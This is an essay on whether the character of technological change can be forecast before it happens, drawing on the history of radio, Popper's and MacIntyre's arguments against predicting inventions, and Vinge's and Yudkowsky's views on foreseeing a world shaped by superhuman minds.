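# Whether future technological change can be described in qualitative terms before it occurs

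## What is a qualitative forecast of technological change?

A qualitative forecast of technological change is a prediction of what kind of change will occur, rather than when or how much. Most technology forecasts give a date or a quantity, such as the year in which a machine will pass some test or the price of a battery in 2035. Governments, companies and investors rely on forecasts of how technology will develop and what will follow from it when they decide what to fund, build or regulate.

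Suppose someone in 1910 had predicted that two in five American households would own a radio by 1930. That is a quantitative forecast, and going by the figures in NPR's *'Broadcasting' has its roots in agriculture* (2025), it would have been correct. But the same person could have believed that households would use their radios to send each other telegrams. A qualitative forecast would describe how people would use radios, without giving numbers, for example by saying that families would listen to concerts broadcast to everyone at once.

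A qualitative forecast can be specific without giving a date or figure, as long as someone could describe beforehand what would make it false. In 1915 J.J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, said that the wireless telephone would mainly reach places where nobody could string wires, as "an extension of the wire system and a feeder to it". The economist Nathan Rosenberg quotes the remark in his 1996 paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, among many failures to foresee what an invention would be used for. Carty's forecast would be false if wireless telephony mostly carried music into living rooms, which is what happened. "Radio will change everything" is vague because no outcome would count against it. A qualitative forecast that could be proved false can be given a probability, just as a forecast of a date can.

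Adding numbers does not make a vague forecast precise either. A forecast that gives a date must also describe what will happen on that date, so every quantitative forecast includes a qualitative one. A vague description makes the date vague too.

### Four levels of description

A forecast about the character of a change can describe any of four things:

1. The device: what the thing will be and what it will physically do.
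2. Its uses: who will operate it, and for what.
3. Its social consequences: what will change in work, trade, politics or private life because people use it that way.
4. The categories people will later use for it: the concepts, such as "firm", "labour" or "broadcasting", under which they will sort and interpret events once the technology is ordinary.

Forecasts tend to get harder further down the list. Devices are the easiest to forecast, since physics and the current state of laboratory work limit what can appear, but experts still get them wrong. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg notes that within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

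Uses are harder to forecast, and Rosenberg gives several reasons. New technologies arrive in a primitive state, and people judge them by the first version. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. If computers had stayed like that, it would have been reasonable to think the world needed only a few. A use may also depend on another invention that is not ready. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never mattered to communications, and the laser was of little use to telephony until engineers had good optical fibre to carry its light. People also picture a new system as a supplement to the old one, as they did in the 1830s and 1840s when they saw railways as feeders to the canals.

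A technology's social consequences depend on how people use it and on the society it enters. As Rosenberg puts it, nobody can extrapolate social change "out of a piece of hardware". *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the atomic bomb is ready in the early 1930s. The weapon would have been the same, but it would have entered a world of economic depression and rearmament instead of one that two victorious blocs were about to divide. Even a perfect description of the bomb would therefore not have been enough to predict the Cold War. Virmajoki and Laakkonen do not claim to know what would have happened if the bomb had come earlier.

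The categories people will use for new technology are the hardest to foresee, because people settle them only after living with the consequences, and a forecaster has only present words to use. The economic historian Joel Mokyr compared this with biology in a published comment on Rosenberg's paper. Mokyr argued that nobody recognises a new species at the moment it splits off, because the concept "only makes sense in view of the past".

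The ordering is only a tendency. In 1900, someone with no idea of broadcasting could have guessed that cheap long-distance communication would make life on remote farms less lonely.

### Radio at each level

In February 1892, when experimenters could signal without wires across a few hundred metres at best, the English scientist William Crookes described wireless telegraphy in *Some Possibilities of Electricity*. He listed what was missing: simpler ways of generating waves of a chosen length, receivers that would respond only to a narrow range of wavelengths, and some means of aiming the beam. With both instruments set to 50 yards, the receiver might pick up waves of between 45 and 55 yards and no others, much as a tuned radio does. It helped that Crookes had already seen messages sent from one part of a house to another without a connecting wire. He described the device well, but his forecast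 left out what later made long-range radio practical. Thomas White's *Building the Broadcast Band* (2008) traces this to Guglielmo Marconi's discovery that longer waves from a suitable antenna follow the curve of the Earth. Until then, people had assumed that all such waves travelled in straight lines, like light.

Crookes imagined radio being used for private messages, with two friends agreeing on a wavelength and then corresponding in Morse code. He saw one objection, the "want of secrecy", because anyone living within a mile of the sender could listen in. He proposed to address this by aiming the beam, by tuning, and if necessary by writing in code. His article therefore treats as a defect the property that broadcasting depends on, which is that anyone in range can listen.

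Marconi, who made wireless telegraphy into a business, saw it in much the same way. According to Douglas (1987), in *Inventing American Broadcasting, 1899-1922*, he sold to steamship companies and newspapers that already needed to reach particular receivers, and broadcasting was "simply not part of his scheme". Westinghouse, General Electric and American Marconi all thought of radio as a substitute for the telephone, according to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946). Rosenberg also repeats a story about a future leader of the industry who could think of no regular use for public broadcasting except Sunday sermons. The story deserves little weight because it doesn't name the man and Rosenberg takes it from a 1977 book on telecommunications.

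Rosenberg credits David Sarnoff, later the head of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), with foreseeing that radio would bring music and news into every household. The evidence is a memo proposing a "Radio Music Box" that would sit in the home beside the piano and the phonograph. The memo's date is disputed, as the website United States Early Radio History explains. Sarnoff dated it to 1915 or 1916, but researchers have found only a short note from November 1916 that mentions a "music box scheme", and no detailed version from before January 1920. By late 1916, the inventor Lee de Forest was already broadcasting daily from the Bronx, in the city where Sarnoff worked, so the best-known correct forecast of radio's use may have been a generalisation from existing broadcasts. Douglas gives much of the credit for this use of radio to amateurs, who built the first audience by listening for pleasure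 and forced RCA to rethink its business.

By 1922 it was clear that radio would be used for broadcasting. More than 500 stations had opened by the end of that year, according to United States Early Radio History, and magazine writers were predicting how radio would change society. Douglas collected their predictions. The writers expected radio to make Americans think and feel as one people and the "backwoods" to dwindle. They also thought that a single inspiring teacher would lecture to a whole nation of students, and that English would become the world's dominant language because Britain and the United States led in broadcasting. A national audience did form, and President Franklin Roosevelt's Fireside Chats depended on it, but national radio lectures never replaced ordinary classrooms.

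Forecasts of who would pay for broadcasting were less accurate. Sarnoff's memo expected sales of receivers to cover the cost, with a million sets at $75 each bringing in $75 million. That figure was too low, since Douglas puts sales of sets and parts at $60 million in 1922 and $358 million in 1924. The memo also described the industry wrongly, because an RCA committee later concluded that broadcasting could not be supported without advertising. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, thought it "inconceivable" that the country should let radio be "drowned in advertising chatter", in a speech he later quoted in American Heritage's *radio gets policeman*. This was as much a wish as a forecast. But both men knew the device and knew or had guessed its use, and they still misjudged the basic economics of the business.

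The category of broadcasting took longest to settle. "Broadcasting" was a farmer's word for scattering seed across a field. By 1913 American officials were using it, in a government catalogue that White quotes, for weather reports sent by radiotelegraph to "anybody who has the will and the apparatus" to receive them. Congress had written the Radio Act of 1912 with two-way communication in mind, and the law had no category for a service in which stations transmitted to the public. Westinghouse used a special amateur call sign when it sent out election results from Pittsburgh on 2 November 1920. White thinks the most likely reason is indecision over how to classify a station that offered entertainment. The Bureau of Navigation did not make room for broadcasting until 1 December 1921, when it added a clause to an existing class of commercial licence.

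Within months, the Radio Service Bulletin (1922) distinguished "private" broadcasting, which a store or newspaper would provide at its own expense, from "toll" broadcasting, in which the station charged others to use its transmitter. According to Time's *Science* column, a manufacturers' committee wanted to call it "radiocasting" because "broadcasting" referred to sowing seed. Radio Broadcast's *Radio Technicians Should Not Attempt Philology* mocked dealers who had just found that meaning in a dictionary. Congress defined broadcasting in the Communications Act of 1934. NPR points out that people now apply the word to cable channels and streaming services, which do not broadcast in the government's sense.

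Someone in 1892 with a flawless description of the device would still have lacked the concepts of "station", "listener" and "programme" in the senses that people took for granted by the 1930s. Those concepts were probably less far out of reach than the story suggests. Sarnoff's memo mentions earlier, failed attempts to bring music into homes by wire, and weather officials in 1913 already had the idea of sending a message to anyone who cared to pick it up. The ideas were available, but few people had combined them and regarded the result as the main purpose of radio.

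Radio may also be an unusually bad case. The economist Luc Soete, who also commented on Rosenberg's paper, suspected that historians are drawn to technologies whose effects surprised people. He thought there was much less uncertainty in chip design, where engineers follow a fairly straight path of miniaturisation, than in drug research. Rosenberg conceded that the evidence was anecdotal but pointed out that the anecdotes cover many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. The radio story is good evidence that a forecaster can be right about a device and wrong about everything built on it, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

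### Why the question presses for AI

Forecasting of artificial intelligence has concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026 by the American policy research organisation RAND. The review covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of trends. It separates three stages: a system with some capability exists, people deploy it widely, and it begins to transform society. They found that most methods primarily forecast the demonstration of a capability, and fewer directly forecast deployment or social transformation. The three stages correspond fairly well to the device, its uses and its social consequences, but none corresponds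 to categories.

The review was not systematic, and its focus on quantitative and semi-quantitative methods would have led it to include less of the work that describes consequences in words. Language models drafted most of its prose, which the researchers then checked. The finding is still plausible, and one of the surveys the review covers shows why it matters. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time an economy takes to adopt a technology, and some reflects how the survey framed its questions. Either way, describing the event differently changed the median date by decades. The term "AGI" has the same problem because some definitions are based on economically valuable work and others on the independent pursuit of goals or the automation of AI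 research itself. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The speed of change gives this question practical consequences. Thirty years passed between Crookes's article and the radio boom, so people had time to correct mistaken expectations. Factory electrification in the United States took two to four decades to show up in productivity across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and the RAND researchers warn against assuming that the old gaps between capability, deployment and transformation will hold for AI. If those gaps shrink, governments will not be able to wait to see how people use the technology before writing rules for it. They would need some idea of what to prepare for, and a date for AGI would not help them decide whether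 to prepare to retrain clerks who have lost their jobs or to tax companies that have no employees.

Opinions on whether anyone can describe technological change qualitatively before it occurs fall roughly into three groups. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that it is impossible in principle, at least where the change depends on ideas that nobody has yet had. The economist Robin Hanson holds that existing theory makes it possible, because much of present social science should still apply in unfamiliar conditions. Others, including Sarma and colleagues, would largely replace prediction with preparation for a range of futures, using scenarios (connected stories of how things could unfold) or backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there.

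## Can an invention be described before anyone has made it?

Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre both argued that nobody can fully describe an invention in advance, because anyone who could would already have it. Popper's argument is about knowledge in general, and MacIntyre's is about new concepts. Both make a correct point about logic, but people can know a good deal about a thing they do not have, which neither argument rules out.

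### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, put the short form of his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws, and that scientists who discover those laws can predict where a society is heading. Marx's sequence from feudalism through capitalism to socialism was a leading example. The argument runs:

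1. Growing human knowledge has a strong influence on the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that corresponds to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has an impossible aim, and it collapses.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population would outrun the food supply. People later learned to grow far more food, and Malthus could not have known what they would learn. But the example is weaker than it looks, because Malthus could have allowed for farmers finding some way to raise yields, even though he could not have described the chemistry of artificial fertiliser. That alone would have undermined his conclusion.

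Few people would dispute the first premise, at least for technology. McDonough objects that this premise is ambiguous because it mentions "human knowledge", while the second premise covers only scientific knowledge. Many inventions, including the wheel and the sail, came from craft, so Popper needs the second premise to cover craft knowledge too.

The step from the premises to the third statement is less secure. An unpredictable cause can have a predictable effect when many different causes would have the same effect. Someone in 1800 who expected artificial light to become cheaper did not need to know about kerosene or the filament lamp, since either would have made the forecast come true. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, similarly distinguishes predicting roughly how a social system will develop from predicting "in high resolution" what a group will do on a given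 day. He notes that nobody in the philosophy of social science expects the second kind of prediction. Lohse rejects three other arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, which appeal to the hidden internal history of organisations, to chaos, and to laws that connect individuals with societies in ways nobody could derive.

In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper wrote that he had refuted the prediction of historical developments only so far as they may be "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". He accepted that economists could still predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. This exception is more useful for forecasting tax revenue than for forecasting technology, because technological change consists largely of growing knowledge.

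The same distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts explains why Popper did not treat astronomy as a model for predicting social change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought most scientific predictions have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, whereas a modern society is neither isolated nor repetitive.

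### Does Popper win by definition?

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. Popper thought this premise convincing in itself, because if human knowledge grows at all, nobody can "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

David Gordon, in *Popper and the Course of History* (Mises Wire), replies that Popper has made this true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, nobody can have any of it now. But someone could still predict what people will later accept as knowledge, and a successful prediction would fall outside the definition. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question you don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any questions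 the class can't answer.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because Popper's remark begins with "if". He assumes that knowledge will grow, and if it does, people tomorrow will know some things that nobody knows today. Gordon would expect this too, but he objects that the expectation rests on past experience, whereas Popper presented it as logic.

The sound part of Popper's reasoning can be stated exactly. Suppose nobody yet knows that a statement *p* is true. If a forecaster knew that scientists would one day know *p*, the forecaster could infer that *p* is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. The forecaster would then already know *p*, which contradicts the assumption. So nobody can know in advance that scientists will come to know *p*.

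Many useful forecasts do not have that form. A forecaster can say that scientists will find out *whether p* is true without saying what the answer will be, or can give *p* a probability of 70 per cent without knowing that it is true. A forecaster can also say that engineers will find *a way* to do something without knowing how they will do it. Gordon mentions that people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to build a set, although he doesn't base his argument on this example.

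Gordon's other objection is that ignorance of some of the future is compatible with knowledge of the rest. Even if Popper is right, people might still know that capitalism is doomed. A follower of Popper could answer that new knowledge might upset this prediction too. McDonough gives the example of Marx, who published an account of capitalism's weaknesses and so gave capitalists a chance to correct them and prevent the revolution. Gordon says that there is an obvious Popperian rejoinder and that it fails, but he doesn't state the rejoinder or explain why it fails. If he has this one in mind, it probably works against some forecasts but not others, because people can use what they learn to avert a revolution but not an eclipse.

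### Can a predictor foresee its own results?

Popper conceded that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a proof. He said he had one elsewhere, and it appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982), most of which he had written by 1962. The book's larger purpose was to defend human freedom against Pierre-Simon Laplace's claim that an intelligence with complete knowledge of the present could calculate the entire future. In an interview recounted in *The Popper Paradox*, Popper said that on the determinist view he opposed, enough chemistry and physics would let you predict what Mozart will write tomorrow. Anyone who predicted the music in full would already have it, and the same difficulty arises for inventions.

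Popper's most relevant objection to Laplace here is that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Several of his other objections have little to do with inventions. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, gives most space to one of these, that tiny errors in measuring the present can produce enormous errors about the future.

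Suppose a machine is due to produce a new theorem at noon, and at nine someone asks it what the theorem will be. If it works out the answer by ten, it has produced the theorem at ten. If the answer takes until noon or later, it is too late to be a prediction. Making the machine faster brings forward both the prediction and the theorem. Popper then applied the argument to groups, treating scientists who exchange results as one large predictor, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

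Critics have mostly focused on whether the predictor is inside or outside the world it predicts. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) points out that Popper's predicting machines are physical objects inside that world, and suggests that his notion of predictability may therefore lack generality. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) separate two kinds of predictability on this basis. An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict its every future state, but it does not follow that a part of the universe could. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) argues that Popper confused determinism with predictability. These are good objections to an argument about whether the universe is deterministic, but they are less helpful to forecasters, because all forecasters are inside the universe.

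In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that an argument about self-prediction does not rule out Alice predicting what Bob will do. Bob might defy the prediction if he knew it, but Alice can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, likewise thinks such defiance shows very little, because nobody can make a prediction while also acting to prove it wrong.

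In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way to encrypt messages with a key that anyone may see. The agency kept the method secret until 1997. Three researchers in the United States independently found essentially the same method in 1977. Cocks could have described their discovery at any time in the preceding four years, but only because he had already made it himself. The case is therefore consistent with Popper's claim that a society cannot predict its own future knowledge. It also offers little help to ordinary forecasters, who rarely know of a discovery years before the rest of the field they are forecasting.

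A more general weakness of Popper's proof is that it rules out only complete predictions of a predictor's own future results. The predictor can still work out a lot about those results in advance. Suppose a computer has started to search for the millionth prime number. Before it finishes, anyone can say that the answer will be odd. A standard approximation puts the *n*th prime near *n*(ln *n* + ln ln *n* − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million, this gives about 15.44 million, which is about 0.3 per cent below the actual answer of 15,485,863. The computer could have made this estimate itself in a fraction of the time the search takes.

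Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of Popper's case is sound. In 1978 Peter Urbach published "Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?" In 2004 Eerik Lagerspetz reconstructed the argument from the growth of knowledge and defended it against some critics, but concluded that it is itself based on a weak form of historicism. His conclusion is understandable, because the first premise is a generalisation about what drives history, and Popper's argument requires it to remain true.

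In *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (1993) (not the economist Nathan Rosenberg) shares the logical positivists' commitment to prediction, holding that additions to scientific knowledge must withstand tests of predictive success. For anyone who accepts that standard, an argument that innovation makes society unpredictable casts doubt on whether social science produces knowledge at all, as well as on forecasting.

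### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher MacIntyre took up the question in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces the chapter to a long campaign against rule by managers and experts who claim to predict and control human behaviour. A Dallas Baptist University course outline, *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, lists four sources of unpredictability from the chapter: people cannot foresee new concepts, they cannot guarantee their own later decisions, they act on imperfect information about one another, as players do in a game, and accidents happen. MacIntyre also accepted that much of social life is predictable, including scheduled activities and statistical regularities.

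MacIntyre illustrated the argument about concepts, the one that bears on inventions, with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to explain a rim, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by explaining it.

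To predict an invention, a forecaster has to say what it is, which requires having the concept of it. If the invention consists essentially in working out that concept, the forecaster has made the invention in the course of predicting it. MacIntyre concluded, in a passage Ballor quotes in *Tempering predictions of progress*, that "the notion of the prediction of radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent". This is a stronger claim than Popper's, which was that a certain kind of prediction is impossible.

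The Stone Age forecaster could have had the concept of a wheel without knowing how to make one that worked. David Anthony, an anthropologist quoted in Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, calls the combination of wheel and axle "the stroke of brilliance", but adds that making one was also difficult. The wheel did not appear until about 3500 BC, when people were already casting alloys and building canals. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, a wheel made with the tools of the time would wobble and wear through the axle if it was thin throughout, and would be too heavy if it was thick throughout. The solution was a thin wheel with a thick hub, which someone who had only the words "rim", "hub" and "axle" would not have known.

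American patent law divides invention into two steps (Seymore 2025). The first, "conception", is forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention, and the second is putting that idea into practice. This doctrine fits MacIntyre's view that a full enough description is a large part of inventing something, but it sets a high standard for "full" and treats the description as one of two steps.

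A description can also be complete and still be wrong. The patent firm Keltie considers an "invention machine", an AI system that publishes descriptions of inventions in bulk without testing them. Without experimental data, the system would have no way to separate correct extrapolations from incorrect ones, and would probably publish them all. If one turned out to be right, it would be odd to say that the machine had known the invention would work. Similarly, MacIntyre's forecaster may describe the cart correctly but does not know that it will work until somebody builds it.

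It is also unclear which innovations count as "radical" in MacIntyre's argument. Ballor applies the argument to a speech in which Bill Gates predicted speech recognition, tablets that read handwriting, and touch screens. He says it does not apply to these forecasts because they combined existing concepts. That seems right, but almost any invention combines existing concepts if you break it down far enough. The wheel combines a roller with a fixed platform. Unless there is some way to identify radical concepts without first checking whether anyone predicted them, a defender of MacIntyre can dismiss every successful forecast by saying the innovation was not radical. Gordon's complaint against Popper would then apply to MacIntyre as well.

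### Describing a thing by what it does

The main objection to both arguments is that a forecaster can describe an invention by what it would do or the problem it would solve, without describing how it works. The functional description "a cart that lets one ox move what ten men cannot carry" identifies the wheel without mentioning rims or axles. Crookes's 1892 list of what wireless telegraphy lacked was also a functional description, since he left others to work out how to build the missing parts.

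*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) gives a reason to expect that inventions can often be described before anyone has made them. Arthur, an economist who studied how people arrived at radar, the turbojet and other radically new technologies, argues that invention always links a purpose with an effect that can serve it. The process can start from either one. When it starts from a purpose, people know what they want before they have any idea how to get it, so for a time they can describe only what the invention should do.

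Mathematics offers an unusually clean example. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann was studying how the prime numbers are distributed, using what mathematicians now call the zeta function. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, it is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and it can be extended to every other complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This became the Riemann hypothesis, and for 167 years nobody could prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day Lean's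 community certified it as correct, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

Throughout those 167 years, mathematicians could state the theorem precisely, and they knew what would count as a proof or a counterexample. They could also work out what would follow if it was true. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that, if the hypothesis was true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* could be wrong by no more than a constant times √*x* ln *x*. But nobody could write out the proof, because writing it out in full is the same as having it. MacIntyre's argument therefore holds for the proof but not for the theorem.

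Mathematicians also foresaw at least one practical use. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to work only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. The new proof covers that form too, according to Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis". But in 2002, 24 years before the proof, three Indian computer scientists found a fast test that did not depend on any unproved assumption. Miller correctly described what the theorem would make possible, but an accurate description of this kind can still mislead a forecaster about what will matter, because a different discovery may provide the same capability first.

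Mathematics is also a favourable case, because the statement of a theorem specifies exactly what would count as success. Functional descriptions of machines are usually looser. "A flying machine" covers balloons, gliders and jet airliners, which had very different effects on trade and war. A functional description may also pick out something that cannot exist, such as the perpetual motion machine, which people have described for centuries. The Riemann hypothesis could have been false, in which case people would have spent 167 years describing a proof that could not exist. So a forecaster needs some reason beyond the description itself to think that the function is achievable.

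### Problems that nobody has posed

An invention can be described by its function only if someone has already thought of that function. Riemann could state his hypothesis because mathematicians already had a theory of functions of complex numbers. A mathematician studying primes in 1650 could not have asked where the zeros of the zeta function lie. They could have asked for a better way to count primes, but that request would have fitted many later results besides Riemann's hypothesis.

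The history of encryption gives a technological example of the same limit. Three years before Cocks found his method, James Ellis, also at GCHQ, argued that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret. He had no practical way of doing this, but he described what a method would have to do, and Cocks's method fitted that description. The description was itself the radical step, because cryptographers had generally assumed that the two sides had to share a secret key. A forecaster who predicted public-key encryption before Ellis would therefore have been the first to think of it.

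Part of MacIntyre's argument still holds, and it applies more to posing a problem than to solving it. If people need a new concept to say what they are looking for, nobody can describe the invention by its function without first coming up with that concept. Once someone has posed the problem, the solution may take three years, as it did at GCHQ, or 167 years, but forecasters can describe it by its function throughout that time.

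Some inventors do not identify a problem before they find its solution. In Arthur's account, an inventor may start with an effect and then look for a use for it. Seymore points to discoveries made by luck, which do not fit the legal picture of an inventor who first forms a complete idea and then carries it out. Seymore argues that courts have dealt with these discoveries through legal fictions, pretending that the required steps took place. If the inventors had no description of what they were about to find, outside forecasters were unlikely to have one.

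Nobody appears to have measured what share of important inventions falls into this group. If most inventions answer a need people have already stated, then Popper and MacIntyre have identified a real but small gap in what forecasters can describe. But if the most important inventions create their own problems, the gap covers the inventions forecasters would most want to describe. As Ballor notes, past experience makes it quite likely that radical innovations will keep occurring. That gives people reason to expect surprises but no idea what they will be.

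### What the arguments rule out at each level of description

For devices, the arguments rule out a complete working description by anyone who has not made the invention. Someone could still describe what the device will do, which parts are missing and what physics forbids. This is roughly what engineers put in a specification, and it is often enough for planning. For example, a government that knew in 1970 that strangers would someday be able to exchange secret messages could have started thinking about what this meant for its spies without knowing the mathematics.

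The idea is a larger part of inventing a new use than of inventing a device. Someone who describes a jet engine's function still has years of engineering ahead, but once wireless transmitters exist, someone who describes using one to play music to every household has done most of the inventing. Seymore lists newly discovered uses for old things among the inventions that fit the legal model poorly. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies more strongly to uses than to devices. It is weaker where a new technology serves an old want, such as talking to relatives or keeping food fresh, since anyone can name the want.

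MacIntyre's argument does not directly apply to the social consequences of a technology, because these are not inventions. Popper's does, because people may learn something that changes the outcome, possibly from the forecast itself. He allowed conditional forecasts, such as "if machines can do clerical work for less than a clerk's wage, offices will employ fewer clerks". Such a forecast can be as specific as the forecaster wants, and people can test its reasoning before the machine exists. Predicting what will happen also requires estimating whether the condition will be met and whether other discoveries will interfere, and neither argument provides a way to do that.

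MacIntyre's argument applies best to categories. A category is a concept, so describing it leaves no mechanism to discover. Anyone who fully predicts what concept people will use in fifty years already has that concept. The argument therefore rules out predicting a category without having it, but someone could still develop one early, without knowing whether other people would adopt it. American weather officials, for instance, had the idea of broadcasting years before the licensing rules provided for it.

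## Can anything be said about a world shaped by minds more capable than ours?

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments apply to every invention, including the wheel. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought that creating minds more intelligent than ours would make all later inventions much harder to foresee. Those minds would do the inventing, and human forecasters would have to anticipate the results of thinking they could not do themselves.

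### Vinge's singularity

Vinge set out the idea at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In his paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might arise in a computer, in a large network, in people closely connected to computers, or through biological improvements to the brain. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

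Vernor Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that minds able to simulate the results of actions far faster than people can would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. Animals often solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before trying it.

Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which is better in some further way that he found hard to specify. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and copy or merge parts of themselves. He thought their world would be "too different to fit into the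 classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate minds that communicate only slowly. So he expected people's categories to fail, as well as their forecasts of devices.

The idea came partly from writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an online article on reasoning about smarter minds, quotes Vinge's recollection of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor, John Campbell, rejected the story in a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge believed other writers of technically careful science fiction were running into "an opaque wall across the future".

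Yet his paper contains several qualitative forecasts about the world he called unknowable. He expected very fast communication between minds to be central to the new era, and human-level minds to serve as components of larger ones. He also thought that knowledge and memory need never be lost.

The phrase "event horizon" comes from later writers and does not appear in the paper. One of them, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, used it to name one of three schools of thought about the singularity. Yudkowsky (2007) separated the school's core claim, that smarter minds will create a future far stranger than most science fiction, from its strong claim, that this future is "absolutely unpredictable". The metaphor fits only the strong claim, since an outside observer can see nothing that happens beyond a black hole's event horizon.

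People now use both terms for different ideas. Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book helped popularise "the singularity" according to Fortune (2026), predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who extrapolates trends past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the strong claim. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", and that the results so far were "much less weird" than he would have expected. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, which is a separate matter from whether anyone can foresee what comes next.

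### Why nobody can predict a better player's moves

The usual argument for the strong claim uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If an ordinary player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, that player could make the same moves and play as well as Deep Blue. Ordinary players cannot play that well, so they cannot predict all its moves. By the same reasoning, anyone who could always predict a superintelligence's actions would also be a superintelligence.

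Like MacIntyre's argument about the wheel, this one is valid but narrow. It does not rule out predicting some of the moves, since even a beginner can often guess that a computer will recapture a queen. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that the limit applies to people working "without machine aid". This qualification matters because a second copy of the program could supply the moves.

In principle, a person could also work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. But the machine examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. At one position a minute, a person would need almost 70,000 years to examine that many. Deep Blue's programmers understood how it chose its moves, so the obstacle is time. The chess argument therefore gives no reason to believe in strongly superhuman minds, whose reasoning people could not follow however long they took.

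The argument's step from unpredictable moves to an unpredictable future depends on the further assumption that people who cannot foresee what a mind will do also cannot foresee the results. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption.

### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels of skill apart, so he would predict the same next move for either man, namely the best one he could find himself. He would still expect Kasparov to win, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would prove him wrong.

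His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport, even if they set off from a different house. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. The outcome is predictable because the friend will choose whichever turns lead to it.

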